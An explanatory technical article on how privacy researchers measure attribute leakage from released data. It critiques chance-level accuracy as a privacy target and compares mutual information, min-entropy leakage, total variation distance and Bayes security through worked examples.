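# Measuring private-attribute leakage, and why chance-level guessing is a weak privacy target

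## What is private-attribute leakage, and what does "no better than chance" mean?

Private-attribute leakage occurs when data a person shares for one purpose lets someone infer a fact about them that the purpose does not require. For example, motion readings from a smartwatch are used to recognise whether the wearer is walking or jogging, but they may also reveal demographic traits or health conditions, as Yang and Ardakanian point out in *CLOAK* (2025). Some protection methods alter such data before it leaves the person's device, aiming to prevent the unwanted inference while keeping the data useful for its intended purpose. Developers usually test these methods by having an attacker guess the hidden fact. The attacker is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories. If it does no better than chance, the developers often declare the fact protected.

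### One recording, two facts

Suppose a company runs a service that recognises spoken digits, and a customer sends it a recording of the word "seven". The company needs only the digit, but the recording also contains information about the customer's gender. Researchers often study this case on AudioMNIST, a dataset that Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*. It holds 30,000 recordings, in which 60 speakers (48 men and 12 women) say each of the ten digits fifty times. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats gender as the attribute to hide and the digit as the attribute to keep. On unaltered recordings, its classifiers identified the digit correctly 99.9% of the time and the gender 99.7% of the time.

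Let X be the recording, S the secret attribute (here gender) and Y the label of the public task (here the digit). The release, Z, is what the attacker sees. It may be an altered recording, numerical features computed from the recording, or only the recogniser's output. Chen and colleagues assume that X fully determines S. Any doubt an attacker has about the speaker's gender then comes from information that was removed or scrambled when X was turned into Z.

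AudioMNIST is an easy test in one respect, because every speaker says every digit equally often, so the digit alone reveals nothing about the speaker's gender. In many real tasks, S and Y are correlated. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that a release that is useful for such a task may still carry information about the secret.

*SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) describes several privacy risks as separate games between an attacker and a system, and attribute inference is one of them. Speaker identification means working out whose voice is on a recording, while membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The formal membership test in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) takes a trained model and a data point, among other inputs, and returns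 yes or no. An attacker can learn a customer's gender from a recording without knowing who the customer is, and even if no model was ever trained on that recording.

Concealing who is speaking does not necessarily conceal the speaker's attributes. Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *VoxGuard*, therefore separate "user privacy" from "attribute privacy". They report that simple attacks recovered gender and accent almost perfectly from speech anonymised to conceal the speaker's identity. Attributes can also help identify a speaker. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, described 72 celebrity speakers by gender, age group, accent and profession, and found that 38.9% had a unique combination of true attributes. When classifiers inferred the four attributes from unprotected speech, with errors, 31.9% of the speakers still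 had a unique profile.

### Prior, posterior and the optimal attacker

An attacker who knows the make-up of AudioMNIST but has heard nothing yet assigns a probability of 0.8 to "male" and 0.2 to "female". These probabilities are the prior, P(S). After seeing a particular release z, the attacker can revise them. The revised probabilities are the posterior, P(S | Z = z).

Suppose a protection method removes everything about a voice except whether it sounds high or low. If 20% of the speakers are women, and 60% of the women and 10% of the men sound high, then high voices make up 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20 of all releases. The posterior probability that a speaker is female is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6 given a high voice and 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.1 given a low one.

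The optimal attacker (the literature also uses the term "Bayes-optimal adversary") knows these probabilities exactly and always guesses the value with the highest posterior. Here that means "female" for high voices and "male" for low ones, and the guess is right with probability 0.12 + 0.72 = 0.84. In general the optimal attacker's accuracy is

Σ_z P(z) · max_s P(s | z).

No attacker who sees only Z can beat it, because no other guess is more likely to be right for any release.

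A real classifier can score well below chance, and an experiment by Becker and colleagues gives an extreme case. They trained a network to recognise gender on a balanced set of 12 women and 12 men, where it reached about 96% accuracy. They then stretched or compressed the frequencies of the test recordings to give men's voices roughly the pitch of women's, and vice versa. Accuracy dropped to 20.3%, so anyone who reversed every answer would have been right about 80% of the time. When two values are equally common, as here, any guess that ignores the recording is right half the time, so accuracy far below one half is a sign of leakage. The same caution applies to *FeatureSense* (2025), which describes its results for three speaker attributes as close to random guessing and reports that gender accuracy fell from 48.6% to 30%. If the gender label had two equally common values, reversing the classifier's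 answers would give 70% accuracy.

Entropy expresses the attacker's uncertainty as a number. For a secret whose values have probabilities p(s), it is

H(S) = −Σ_s p(s) log₂ p(s),

in bits. Two equally likely values give 1 bit. The 80/20 prior gives 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 0.72 bits, less than 1 because the attacker already has a good idea of the answer. In the invented example a low voice brings the entropy down to 0.47 bits, while a high voice brings it up to 0.97, since the attacker has gone from fairly confident of "male" to nearly undecided. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average is 0.57 bits. The average reduction, about 0.15 bits, is the mutual information between S and Z.

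If high voices were equally common among women and men, neither sound would move the attacker at all. S and Z are independent when this holds for every release, that is, when the posterior always equals the prior:

P(S = s | Z = z) = P(S = s) for every value s and every release z that can occur.

Independence is the plain meaning of "nothing leaked", and Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024) name it as the ideal in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*. Under independence, even the optimal attacker can do no better than guess "male" every time.

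### Three meanings of "random guessing"

An attacker can guess without using the input in several ways, which differ in accuracy. The attacker could say "male" every time, toss a fair coin, or draw each guess from the prior, saying "male" with 80% probability. The machine-learning library scikit-learn implements these strategies in *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier* as "most_frequent", "uniform" and "stratified", respectively. O'Reilly's *Comparing results with a dummy classifier* describes all three as strategies for random guessing.

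Suppose a blind attacker guesses "male" with probability q. If 80% of people are male and 20% are female, the attacker is right with probability 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

| Blind rule | q on an 80/20 attribute | Accuracy, 80/20 | Accuracy, 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Guess drawn from the prior | 0.8 | 68% | 50% |
| Always the most common value | 1 | 80% | 50% |

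On a balanced attribute, accuracy is the same however often the guesser picks each value, which may be why "no better than chance" is used so loosely. On an unbalanced one, accuracy rises steadily with q, the probability of guessing the more common value, and peaks at q = 1. Chance accuracy should mean that peak, because it is the best anyone can do without the release. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) calls this constant guess the "naive attack" and gives its accuracy as 80% for an 80/20 attribute. An attacker who scores 75% on that attribute does worse than someone could with only a census table. Accuracy has to exceed 80% to show that the release helped.

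A baseline that is too low can make an attack look stronger than it is. Rahman and colleagues compare their classifiers with a guess weighted by class. For age, which is split into three groups, this baseline scores 71% and their classifier scores 76% from a single utterance. If the weights are the groups' shares of the test data, the squares of those shares must add up to 0.71, so the largest group makes up about 83% of the data. Always guessing that group would then have scored higher than the classifier.

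It can also make protection look better than the evidence allows. Yang and Ardakanian set chance at 1/k for an attribute with k values, assuming the attacker does not know how common each value is, and define privacy loss as the distance from that figure in either direction. On AudioMNIST, their attacker's accuracy for gender ended within 0.34 percentage points of 50%. They used recordings from all 60 speakers, so unless they rebalanced the test data, the attacker did about 30 points worse than always guessing "male". Such a score is compatible with a large leak. On the unbalanced data, a classifier that labels every woman "female" and mislabels 62.5% of the men the same way would be right exactly half the time, yet every speaker it labels "male" would be a man.

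For accent, which has 16 values, the same definition gives a privacy loss of 47.35 points, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 54%. Yang and Ardakanian explain that the classifier was assigning most recordings to the dominant accent. Chen and colleagues report that always naming the most common accent in this dataset would be 68.3% accurate. The attacker's accuracy is therefore 47 points above chance if chance means guessing uniformly among the 16 accents, but about 15 points below chance if it means always naming the most common one.

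Some researchers avoid the difficulty by changing the score. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, use balanced accuracy, the average of the success rate among men and the success rate among women. The constant guess is right for 100% of men and 0% of women, the guess drawn from the prior for 80% and 20%, and the coin toss for 50% and 50%. All three average 50%, so 50% is the correct baseline for balanced accuracy. A classifier's balanced accuracy equals the ordinary accuracy it would have if the two values were equally common.

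### Chance accuracy as a goal

Researchers use chance-level accuracy as a privacy target, whichever baseline they choose for it. In *Adversarial representation learning for private speech generation*, Ericsson, Östberg and colleagues (2020) altered AudioMNIST recordings to hide gender and counted an accuracy near 50% as more private. They had picked equal numbers of women and men, so chance was 50%. At their tightest limit on distortion, the gender classifier's accuracy on the altered spectrograms (pictures of a sound's frequencies over time) was 48.7%, while the digit classifier's was 81.1%. Both classifiers had been trained only on unaltered recordings. Yang and Ardakanian also state that they aim to reduce the attacker's accuracy to near the level of random guessing.

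Aalmoes and colleagues define a model as satisfying attribute privacy if the attack succeeds only as often as a random guess would. The release they study is a model's prediction, such as a decision on mortgage eligibility, from which an attacker tries to infer race. Chen and colleagues set the zero of their scale at the accuracy of always guessing the same value, and they make the test harder by training their attacker on the altered recordings. Their method reduced gender accuracy from 99.7% to 79.9%, while the digit was still recognisable 96.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues set a stricter standard in principle, because they use "random guessing" only when even the best possible classifier gains nothing from the release.

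If S and Z are independent, no attacker can exceed chance accuracy. Developers who report an attacker at chance infer the converse, that S and Z are independent because the attacker did no better than chance. This inference can fail for at least two reasons. First, they measured the accuracy of one particular classifier, and the optimal attacker may do better. Researchers who trained new classifiers on the finished releases often got higher accuracy. Second, even the optimal attacker only guesses the most probable value of S, so its accuracy can stay at chance when Z shifts the posterior a good deal without changing which value is most probable.

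An attack can be less accurate than a constant guess and still reveal information about people. Mehnaz and colleagues tested an attack that queried a model trained on survey data. Of the 15,235 respondents, 19.8% had the sensitive value of a yes-or-no attribute, so always guessing "no" was right 80.2% of the time. The attack was right only 61.3% of the time. But 25.4% of the respondents it marked "yes" had the sensitive value, compared with 16.3% of those it marked "no", so anyone who saw its guess about a respondent would have had reason to revise the 19.8% estimate up or down. Some of that difference may come from the respondents' other answers, which the attacker also knew, rather than from the model.

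## What does mutual information say about a leak?

Mutual information, the average reduction in an attacker's uncertainty about the secret, counts every change in the posterior, including changes that leave the most probable value where it was. If H(S|Z) stands for the average entropy that remains after the release, then

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z).

Suppose a health app reports to a server whether its user has a certain condition. To protect the user, it sends the true answer with probability 0.75 and the opposite answer with probability 0.25. If half the users have the condition, the entropy H(S) is 1 bit before the report. After either report, the attacker assigns probability 0.75 to the reported value and 0.25 to the other, so the entropy falls to 0.811 bits. The report therefore leaks 0.189 bits. The attacker's best strategy is to guess the reported value, which is correct 75% of the time.

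The same number comes out of a second formula, which compares the posterior with the prior directly:

I(S;Z) = Σ_z P(z) · D(P(S | Z = z) ‖ P(S)), where D(p‖q) = Σ_s p(s) log₂(p(s)/q(s)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In the app's case both reports give 0.75 log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.5) = 0.439 − 0.250 = 0.189. The two formulas agree because the average of the posteriors over all releases equals the prior.

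The second formula shows when the leak is zero. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the average is zero exactly when S and Z are independent. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, call this condition, I(S;Z) = 0, "perfect privacy".

Processing a release cannot increase what it leaks. Suppose someone computes W from Z without any other source of information about S. An attacker who sees both Z and W learns no more about S than one who sees Z alone, and an attacker who sees only W learns no more than one who sees both. This gives the data processing inequality, I(S;W) ≤ I(S;Z). For example, if the server flips the app's report again with probability 0.25 before passing it on, the final report is true with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and the leak falls from 0.189 to 0.046 bits.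 An attacker's guess is also computed from the release, so no attack can extract more than I(S;Z). The inequality does not cover an attacker who combines the release with a second source, such as a pharmacy's records.

### What a small value guarantees

A developer who knows that a release leaks 0.01 bits can use Pinsker's inequality to bound how often an attacker can guess right. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half their divergence, measured with natural logarithms. If the divergence is in bits, the factor of one half becomes (ln 2)/2, or about 0.347.

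The bound on guessing then takes three steps. For a given release z, the attacker's best guess has a posterior probability that exceeds its prior probability by at most the total variation distance between posterior and prior. Its prior probability is at most chance accuracy. Averaging over releases, and using the fact that the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, gives

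accuracy ≤ chance accuracy + √(0.347 · I(S;Z)).

A leak of 0.01 bits thus allows guessing accuracy at most about 5.9 percentage points above chance. For two equally common values, the bound is almost exact at this size, because an app that reported the true value 55.9% of the time would leak 0.01 bits. For the app that reports the true value 75% of the time, the bound on accuracy is 75.6%. The maximum gain in accuracy grows with the square root of the leak, so reducing that gain tenfold requires reducing the leak a hundredfold. To guarantee a gain below 0.6 points, the developer has to hold the leak to about 0.0001 bits.

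Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) used the same steps in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* to prove a more general bound. Whatever the attacker's goal, if the penalty for being wrong is bounded, the benefit of seeing the release is at most a constant times the square root of the mutual information. This bound is looser for a plain guess, because its constant is then four times the one above, so 0.01 bits would allow a gain of 23.5 points.

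Fano's inequality is often more useful for an attribute with many values. Let e be the attacker's error rate and k the number of values. Once the attacker has guessed, there are two things left to be uncertain about: whether the guess is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other k − 1 values is the true one. So

H(S|Z) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(k − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. If a release leaks 0.1 bits about an attribute with ten equally common values, H(S|Z) is 3.22 bits, and solving for the smallest possible e shows that no attacker can be right more than 22.8% of the time. Pinsker's inequality would allow 28.6%.

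In *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2023) solved the inequality numerically in this way. They tested the result on a secret with ten equally likely values, which a mechanism either reported truthfully or replaced with a random value. Over 100,000 simulated attacks, the optimal attacker's success matched the bound. They also bounded how accurately an attacker could infer a patient's variant of a gene from a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The most common of the three variants has a frequency of 36.7%, and the bound on accuracy was about 43% with moderate noise added to the model.

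Simplified versions of Fano's inequality can give much looser bounds. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for two values that needs no numerical solution, but it still permits an accuracy of 80.7% when a release leaks nothing about a balanced attribute. Even the full inequality can permit slightly better than chance accuracy at zero leakage if there are three or more values and some are more common than others. For the warfarin gene, it would permit 37.6%. Pinsker's bound always falls to chance accuracy as the leak goes to zero.

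Both inequalities use mutual information to limit an attacker's accuracy, so if the mutual information is zero, no attacker can beat chance. Wasif, Moore and Cho (2025) rely on this in *RESFL*. Their method is for federated learning, in which several clients train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of data. The public task is detecting people in street scenes, and the secret attribute is perceived skin tone on a ten-level scale. They train the model's features against a built-in adversary that predicts skin tone. In an appendix, they argue from Fano's inequality that as the mutual information between features and skin tone goes to zero, any attacker's error rate approaches 1 − 1/k for k equally common tones, or 90% for ten. The conclusion is correct, but proving it requires the full inequality. The shortened form in the appendix guarantees an error rate of only about 70% at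 zero information.

Showing that the mutual information is small is harder. Wasif and colleagues infer it from the built-in adversary's cross-entropy, the usual training loss for a classifier. That loss equals H(S|Z) plus a penalty for every difference between the classifier's probabilities and the true posterior, so it is never below H(S|Z). Subtracting it from H(S) therefore gives a lower bound on the leak, but the appendix treats the result as an upper bound. If the adversary does badly, the features may contain little information about skin tone, or the adversary may have failed to find it. In their tests, a separate attribute-inference attack succeeded 18.3% of the time, down from 44.3% with standard federated training. If the ten tones were equally common in the test, Fano's inequality implies that the attacker's observations contained at least 0.046 bits of information about skin tone.

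An attacker's observed accuracy can prove that a leak has at least a certain size. To conclude from chance-level accuracy that the leak is small, a developer needs a separate argument about both the attacker and the attribute.

### Smith's two releases

Critics also object that the size of the mutual information is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can guess the secret. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) accepts that zero leakage means independence but calls this "only a sanity check". A useful measure should also make the differences between nonzero leaks meaningful, and Smith constructed two releases that mutual information ranks in the wrong order. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) repeats the example.

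The secret is an 8n-bit number, with all values equally likely. An all-or-nothing release reveals the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise outputs 1. A partial release always reveals n + 1 of the bits and nothing about the rest. Measured by mutual information, the all-or-nothing release leaks about n + 0.169 bits, yet an attacker can guess the secret with probability at least 1/8. The partial release leaks more, n + 1 bits, but an attacker can guess the secret with probability only 2^(−7n+1).

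With n = 2, the secret is one of 65,536 numbers, of which 8,192 are divisible by 8. The secret determines each release, so the leak equals the entropy of the release's output. For the all-or-nothing release, an eighth of the secrets contribute 16 bits each and the other seven eighths contribute log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.193 bits each, for an average of 2 + 0.169 = 2.169 bits. An attacker who sees a multiple of 8 knows the secret, while one who sees a 1 has to guess among the 57,344 numbers that are not divisible by 8.

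| Release, n = 2 | Mutual information | Probability of guessing the secret |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 2.169 bits | 8,193/65,536 ≈ 12.5% |
| Partial | 3 bits | 8/65,536 ≈ 0.012% |

The all-or-nothing release leaks less by this measure but is about a thousand times easier to exploit. Mutual information is an average, so completely exposing one secret in eight adds only 2 bits, while the partial release reveals 3 bits about every secret. Fano's inequality helps little here, because for the partial release it permits a success rate of about 24%, some two thousand times the true figure. Smith points out that nobody can tighten the bound much in general, because the all-or-nothing release comes close to it when n is large.

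Smith proposes measuring leaks by the probability of a correct guess instead of by mutual information, which leads to min-entropy leakage. Mutual information satisfies the formal properties that Issa and colleagues ask of a leakage measure: it is zero only under independence, it obeys the data processing inequality, and the leaks of unrelated pairs add up. But its practical meaning comes from problems of transmitting and compressing data, and they argue that a system designer should be able to say what a given number of bits implies about guessing.

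### How far the objection reaches

Smith's example needs a secret with many possible values, such as a password or an encryption key. With 65,536 values, chance accuracy is 0.0015%, and a leak of 2.169 bits is small compared with the secret's 16 bits. For a leak of that size, Pinsker's bound allows accuracy to rise by as much as 87 points, so it barely limits guessing. A yes-or-no attribute has at most 1 bit to leak, and a release that leaks 0.01 bits cannot raise accuracy by more than 5.9 points, however the leak is distributed. A small mutual information therefore does limit guessing for attributes like gender or the presence of a disease.

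Mutual information can misrank two releases by how well they resist guessing. Suppose half of users have a condition. An app that truthfully reveals whether the user has it 30% of the time, and sends a blank otherwise, leaks 0.3 bits, and an attacker is right 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of the time. An app that always answers but gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time leaks only 0.189 bits, yet an attacker is right 75% of the time. Mutual information limits how accurate an attacker can be, but a developer comparing two releases' resistance to guessing should calculate the accuracy itself.

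Makhdoumi and colleagues answer the complaint about meaning. Their attacker states a probability for each possible value, rather than naming a single one, and receives a penalty of −log q if the true value was given probability q. Under this rule, the best strategy is to state the true posterior, and seeing the release lowers the average penalty by exactly I(S;Z). Mutual information therefore measures how much the release helps someone who needs probabilities, such as an insurer setting a premium.

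This attacker benefits from changes in belief even when they don't change the best guess. Suppose only 20% of the first app's users have the condition. A report of "yes" raises the probability of the condition from 20% to 43%, and a report of "no" lowers it to 8%. Either way, the best guess is that the user doesn't have the condition, so the optimal attacker is right 80% of the time with or without the report. The report doesn't improve accuracy, but it carries 0.123 bits of mutual information about the condition. The survey attack by Mehnaz and colleagues is a real example. It was less accurate than a constant guess, but the frequencies they report imply that its guesses carried about 0.009 bits about the sensitive answer.

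Researchers still used mutual information in 2026, partly because it can express different requirements in the same unit. Zhong and colleagues look for a release Z that is independent of the secret S, heavily compressed relative to the original data X, and useful for the public task Y. They require I(S;Z) to be zero and I(X;Z) to stay below a limit, and they make I(Y;Z) as large as possible.

Others value mutual information because it captures indirect dependence. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study chains of language-model agents in which each agent holds confidential information and passes its output to the next. An output can depend on a secret without stating it, so they measure the mutual information between the final output and all the agents' secrets, and they penalise each agent's own leak during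 training. They prove an upper bound on the total leak in which each agent's leak has twice the weight of the next agent's. If four agents each leak at most 0.01 bits about their own secrets, the bound is 0.15 bits. If each agent's own secret and outside inputs are also independent of everything earlier in the chain, the data processing inequality gives a tighter limit, the plain sum of 0.04 bits.

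Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions*, use mutual information because it is mathematically well behaved. They want to find the largest leak about any one record in a dataset, over all attackers whose uncertainty about the whole dataset is at least some minimum. They can't feasibly search every possible set of prior beliefs, but mutual information is concave in the beliefs about the one record and convex in the beliefs about how the others depend on it. They can therefore optimize one set of beliefs at a time while holding the other fixed, although they prove only that the procedure converges locally.

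*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) applies the data processing inequality directly to an attacker who sees all the intermediate versions of a model during training and tries to reconstruct one training record. Any reconstruction can contain no more information about the record than the model versions do, and the paper derives a minimum reconstruction error from that limit.

*Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) describes a system that strips private details from text before sending it to a language model in the cloud. The paper calls mutual information the classic framework for measuring leakage, but the neural networks that estimate it from data must be trained for each dataset, which is too slow for deciding about one message at a time. The paper instead bases the system's theory on maximal leakage, which bounds how much a release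 can help an attacker guess anything about the data, and on Pufferfish privacy, which limits how far a release can shift an attacker's odds between specified pairs of secrets.

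## How is guessing accuracy turned into a measure of leakage?

Smith's alternative to mutual information assumes an attacker who gets one guess at the secret. Because this threat is concrete, a developer can say what a given leak would let the attacker do.

Measures of this kind are built on the optimal attacker's accuracy. It is convenient to write it with the joint probability P(s,z), the probability that a person has the value s and produces the release z:

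A = Σ_z max_s P(s,z).

This equals the earlier formula, because P(s,z) = P(z) · P(s|z).

A has several names in the literature. Smith calls it the conditional vulnerability of the secret. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) uses the attacker's error rate, 1 − A, which statisticians call the Bayes risk. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) shows that the "adversarial success rate" in studies of private data collection equals A when the secret's values are equally common.

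### Comparing accuracy with chance

For the invented release that reveals only whether a voice sounds high or low, the joint probabilities are:

| | High voice | Low voice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Male | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The largest entries in the two columns add up to A = 0.84, and chance accuracy, C, is the larger row total, 0.80.

The additive gain, A − C, is 0.04, so the release lets the attacker guess correctly for about four more people in every hundred. The ratio A/C is 1.05. Smith defines min-entropy leakage as the logarithm of this ratio, log₂(A/C), which is 0.07 bits here. Min-entropy is −log₂ of the probability that the best guess is correct, and it replaces the ordinary entropy used in mutual information. The release lowers it from 0.32 bits to 0.25 bits.

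Chatzikokolakis and colleagues compare error rates instead:

β = (1 − A)/(1 − C).

In the example, β = 0.16/0.20 = 0.8, so the release removes a fifth of the attacker's errors. Unlike the other measures, β falls as the leak grows. It is 1 when the release does not improve the attacker's accuracy and 0 when the attacker is always right.

For a given prior, C is the same for every release, so all these measures rank releases in the same order. *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) proves this for the gain and the ratio. The choice of measure matters when a developer compares leaks about different secrets. Suppose 1% of people have a disease and a release raises the attacker's accuracy from 99% to 99.9%. The ratio is only 1.009, but β is 0.1 because the release removes nine out of ten errors. For a secret with thousands of possible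 values, β can look reassuring even when the ratio is very large. Smith's all-or-nothing release of a 16-bit number makes a correct guess 8,193 times more likely, yet β is still 0.875.

For an attacker with one guess, min-entropy leakage correctly ranks Smith's all-or-nothing release, which leaks 13 bits, above the partial one, which leaks 3. Lecturers still introduce the measure with these examples, as in Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025). But Smith admits that the probability of the best guess is a "rather crude measure", because it ignores how the remaining probability is spread. For example, a third release, which always reveals everything except the last three bits, also leaks 13 bits. It always leaves the attacker with eight candidates, whereas the all-or-nothing release sometimes reveals the whole secret.

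### Advantage and total variation distance

Cryptographers often measure an attack with a guessing game that has two equally likely secrets. In the usual version, described in *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model* (2025), a challenger tosses a fair coin to choose one of two distributions, draws a message from it, and asks the attacker which distribution it came from. If the attacker is right with probability A, the advantage is 2A − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. Some papers, including that one in its own definition, report A − ½ instead, so an advantage of 0.25 in one paper can mean the same as 0.5 in another.

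The optimal attacker's advantage equals the total variation distance between the releases that the two secrets produce. With equal priors,

A = ½ Σ_z max(P(z|a), P(z|b)).

The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them. Summed over all releases, the averages come to 1, because each secret's probabilities add up to 1. The half-differences come to ½ Σ_z |P(z|a) − P(z|b)|, which is the total variation distance, TV. Therefore

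A = ½ + ½ TV, and 2A − 1 = TV.

This formula matches the earlier definition of TV because the event whose probability differs most is the set of releases more likely under a than under b. The optimal attacker guesses "a" for exactly those releases.

In the voice example, women sound high 60% of the time and men 10%, so the distance is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If women and men were equally common, the attacker would be right 75% of the time. An attacker would do equally well against a system that disclosed the gender of half the speakers and nothing about the rest. For two equally likely values, β is 1 minus the advantage, so here it is also 0.5.

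### How the prior can mislead

The voice release does not change if the service attracts a different mix of customers, but most of its scores do.

| Share of women | Chance accuracy | Optimal accuracy | Gain | Min-entropy leakage | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 0.585 bits | 0.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 84% | 4 points | 0.070 bits | 0.8 |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0 bits | 1 |

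When only 10% of the customers are women, a high voice raises the probability that a customer is female to 40%. The attacker's best guess is still "male", so every measure in the table shows no leak.

A skewed prior can also make a worthless attack look strong. In an example from Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 10% of records are in a model's training data, so always answering "no" to a membership test is 90% accurate. Subtracting chance accuracy corrects this score, but it does not make results from different populations comparable.

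In website fingerprinting, an attacker watches encrypted traffic and guesses which site a person is visiting. Choosing between two sites is much easier than choosing among a hundred, so accuracies from studies with different numbers of sites are not comparable. One popular site that is easy to recognise can also raise the average accuracy considerably.

### Bayes security

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues remove the dependence on the prior by taking the lowest value of β over all possible priors. They call this minimum Bayes security, written β*. They prove that it always occurs when two values have probability ½ each and all others have probability zero. The two values are the ones whose releases are easiest to tell apart, and

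β* = 1 − max_{a,b} TV(P(Z|a), P(Z|b)).

For the voice release, β* is 0.5 regardless of the share of women. For an attribute with 16 values, such as accent in AudioMNIST, a developer would compare all 120 pairs of values and take the largest distance.

The proof has two steps. The first reduces the search to priors spread evenly over some set of values. When two populations are mixed, an attacker who knows which population each person came from can do at least as well as one who does not, so the error rate in the mixture is at least the average of the two separate error rates. Any prior can also be split into even priors whose blind-guessing errors average exactly to its own. For example, a prior of 50%, 30% and 20% is a mixture with weight 0.2 on the first value alone, 0.2 on an even split between the first two, and 0.6 on an even split among all three. The blind-guessing errors of these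 parts are 0, ½ and ⅔, and their weighted average is 0.5, which is the blind-guessing error of the original prior. So β for the mixture cannot be lower than the lowest β among its parts (leaving out the part with a single value, where there is nothing to guess).

The second step shows that two values are enough. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues start from an even split over three or more values and drop the value that adds least to the attacker's accuracy, compared with naming the next most likely value instead. They prove that this does not raise β, so they can repeat it until two values remain. With two equally likely values, the error rate is ½ − ½ TV and the chance error is ½, so β = 1 − TV.

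Braun and colleagues constructed two releases that illustrate the second step. Suppose a survey asks for one of three equally common income bands. The even release reports the true band with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. The one-sided release reports the true band with probability 2/3 and otherwise reports the next band up, wrapping from the highest to the lowest. The attacker guesses correctly two thirds of the time with either release, so β is 0.5 for both. If the attacker already knows that one band is impossible, β stays at 0.5 for the even release but falls to 1/3 for the one-sided release. The two releases therefore differ in Bayes security.

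Once a developer knows β*, it limits the attacker's accuracy for any prior:

A ≤ 1 − β*(1 − C).

With 20% women, the bound for the voice release is 90%, compared with a true value of 84%. With equal numbers of women and men, it is exactly 75%.

Using the prior that maximizes the ratio A/C gives a different guarantee. Braun and colleagues prove that the ratio is highest when all values are equally common, and that it then equals Σ_z max_s P(z|s), whose logarithm is maximal leakage. For the voice release, this sum is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. With 20% women, the resulting upper bound on accuracy is 1.5 × 80% = 120%, which is uninformative because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues recommend the ratio for secrets with many, roughly equally common values, and Bayes security when only a few values are likely. In their simulations with ten possible secrets, each bound was generally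 tighter in the setting they recommend it for. The Bayes security bound could still be loose if the likely secrets were not the ones easiest to tell apart.

Another example from Braun and colleagues shows how far the two can differ. Suppose a secret has 1,024 possible values. One program reveals the secret if it is 0 or 1, and otherwise outputs a random number from the remaining 1,022. A second program outputs the true value with probability 3/1,024, and otherwise a random wrong value. Under a uniform prior, both programs triple the attacker's chance of guessing the secret, from about 0.1% to 0.3%. But if the attacker has already narrowed the secret down to 0, 1 or one other value, all equally likely, the first program raises accuracy from 33% to 100%. The second program raises accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points under any prior. Bayes security is 0 for the first program and 0.998 for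 the second.

Bayes security can also be too pessimistic. If a release is computed without randomness, β* is 0 unless every secret produces the same output. For example, if an app reports only whether its user is over 65, an attacker can distinguish a 40-year-old from a 70-year-old with certainty, so the app's Bayes security is 0. But if a hundred ages were equally common, the report would raise the chance of guessing a user's exact age only from 1% to 2%.

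Bayes security can also be too reassuring, because it averages over releases. Suppose an app discloses the true answer for one user in a hundred, chosen at random, and sends a blank for everyone else. Its Bayes security is 0.99, and an attacker guessing a balanced attribute is right only 50.5% of the time. Yet with a million users, the app reveals the true answers of 10,000 people. Local differential privacy, which limits what every single release can reveal, would rule this app out.

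Researchers have applied these measures to trained models. *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (2024) derives the Bayes security of models trained with DP-SGD, an algorithm that adds noise to each training step. Without assumptions about the data, a bound on attribute inference can be no tighter than the bound on membership inference, because in the worst case the two attacks are equally easy. The paper gets tighter bounds by tracking how much each training record's gradient (the direction of the next update) would change if the person's attribute had a different value. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) keeps the prior in the calculation and uses the attacker's smallest possible error to bound how well they can infer a yes-or-no attribute when one answer is more common than the other.

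### Attackers who want something other than an exact guess

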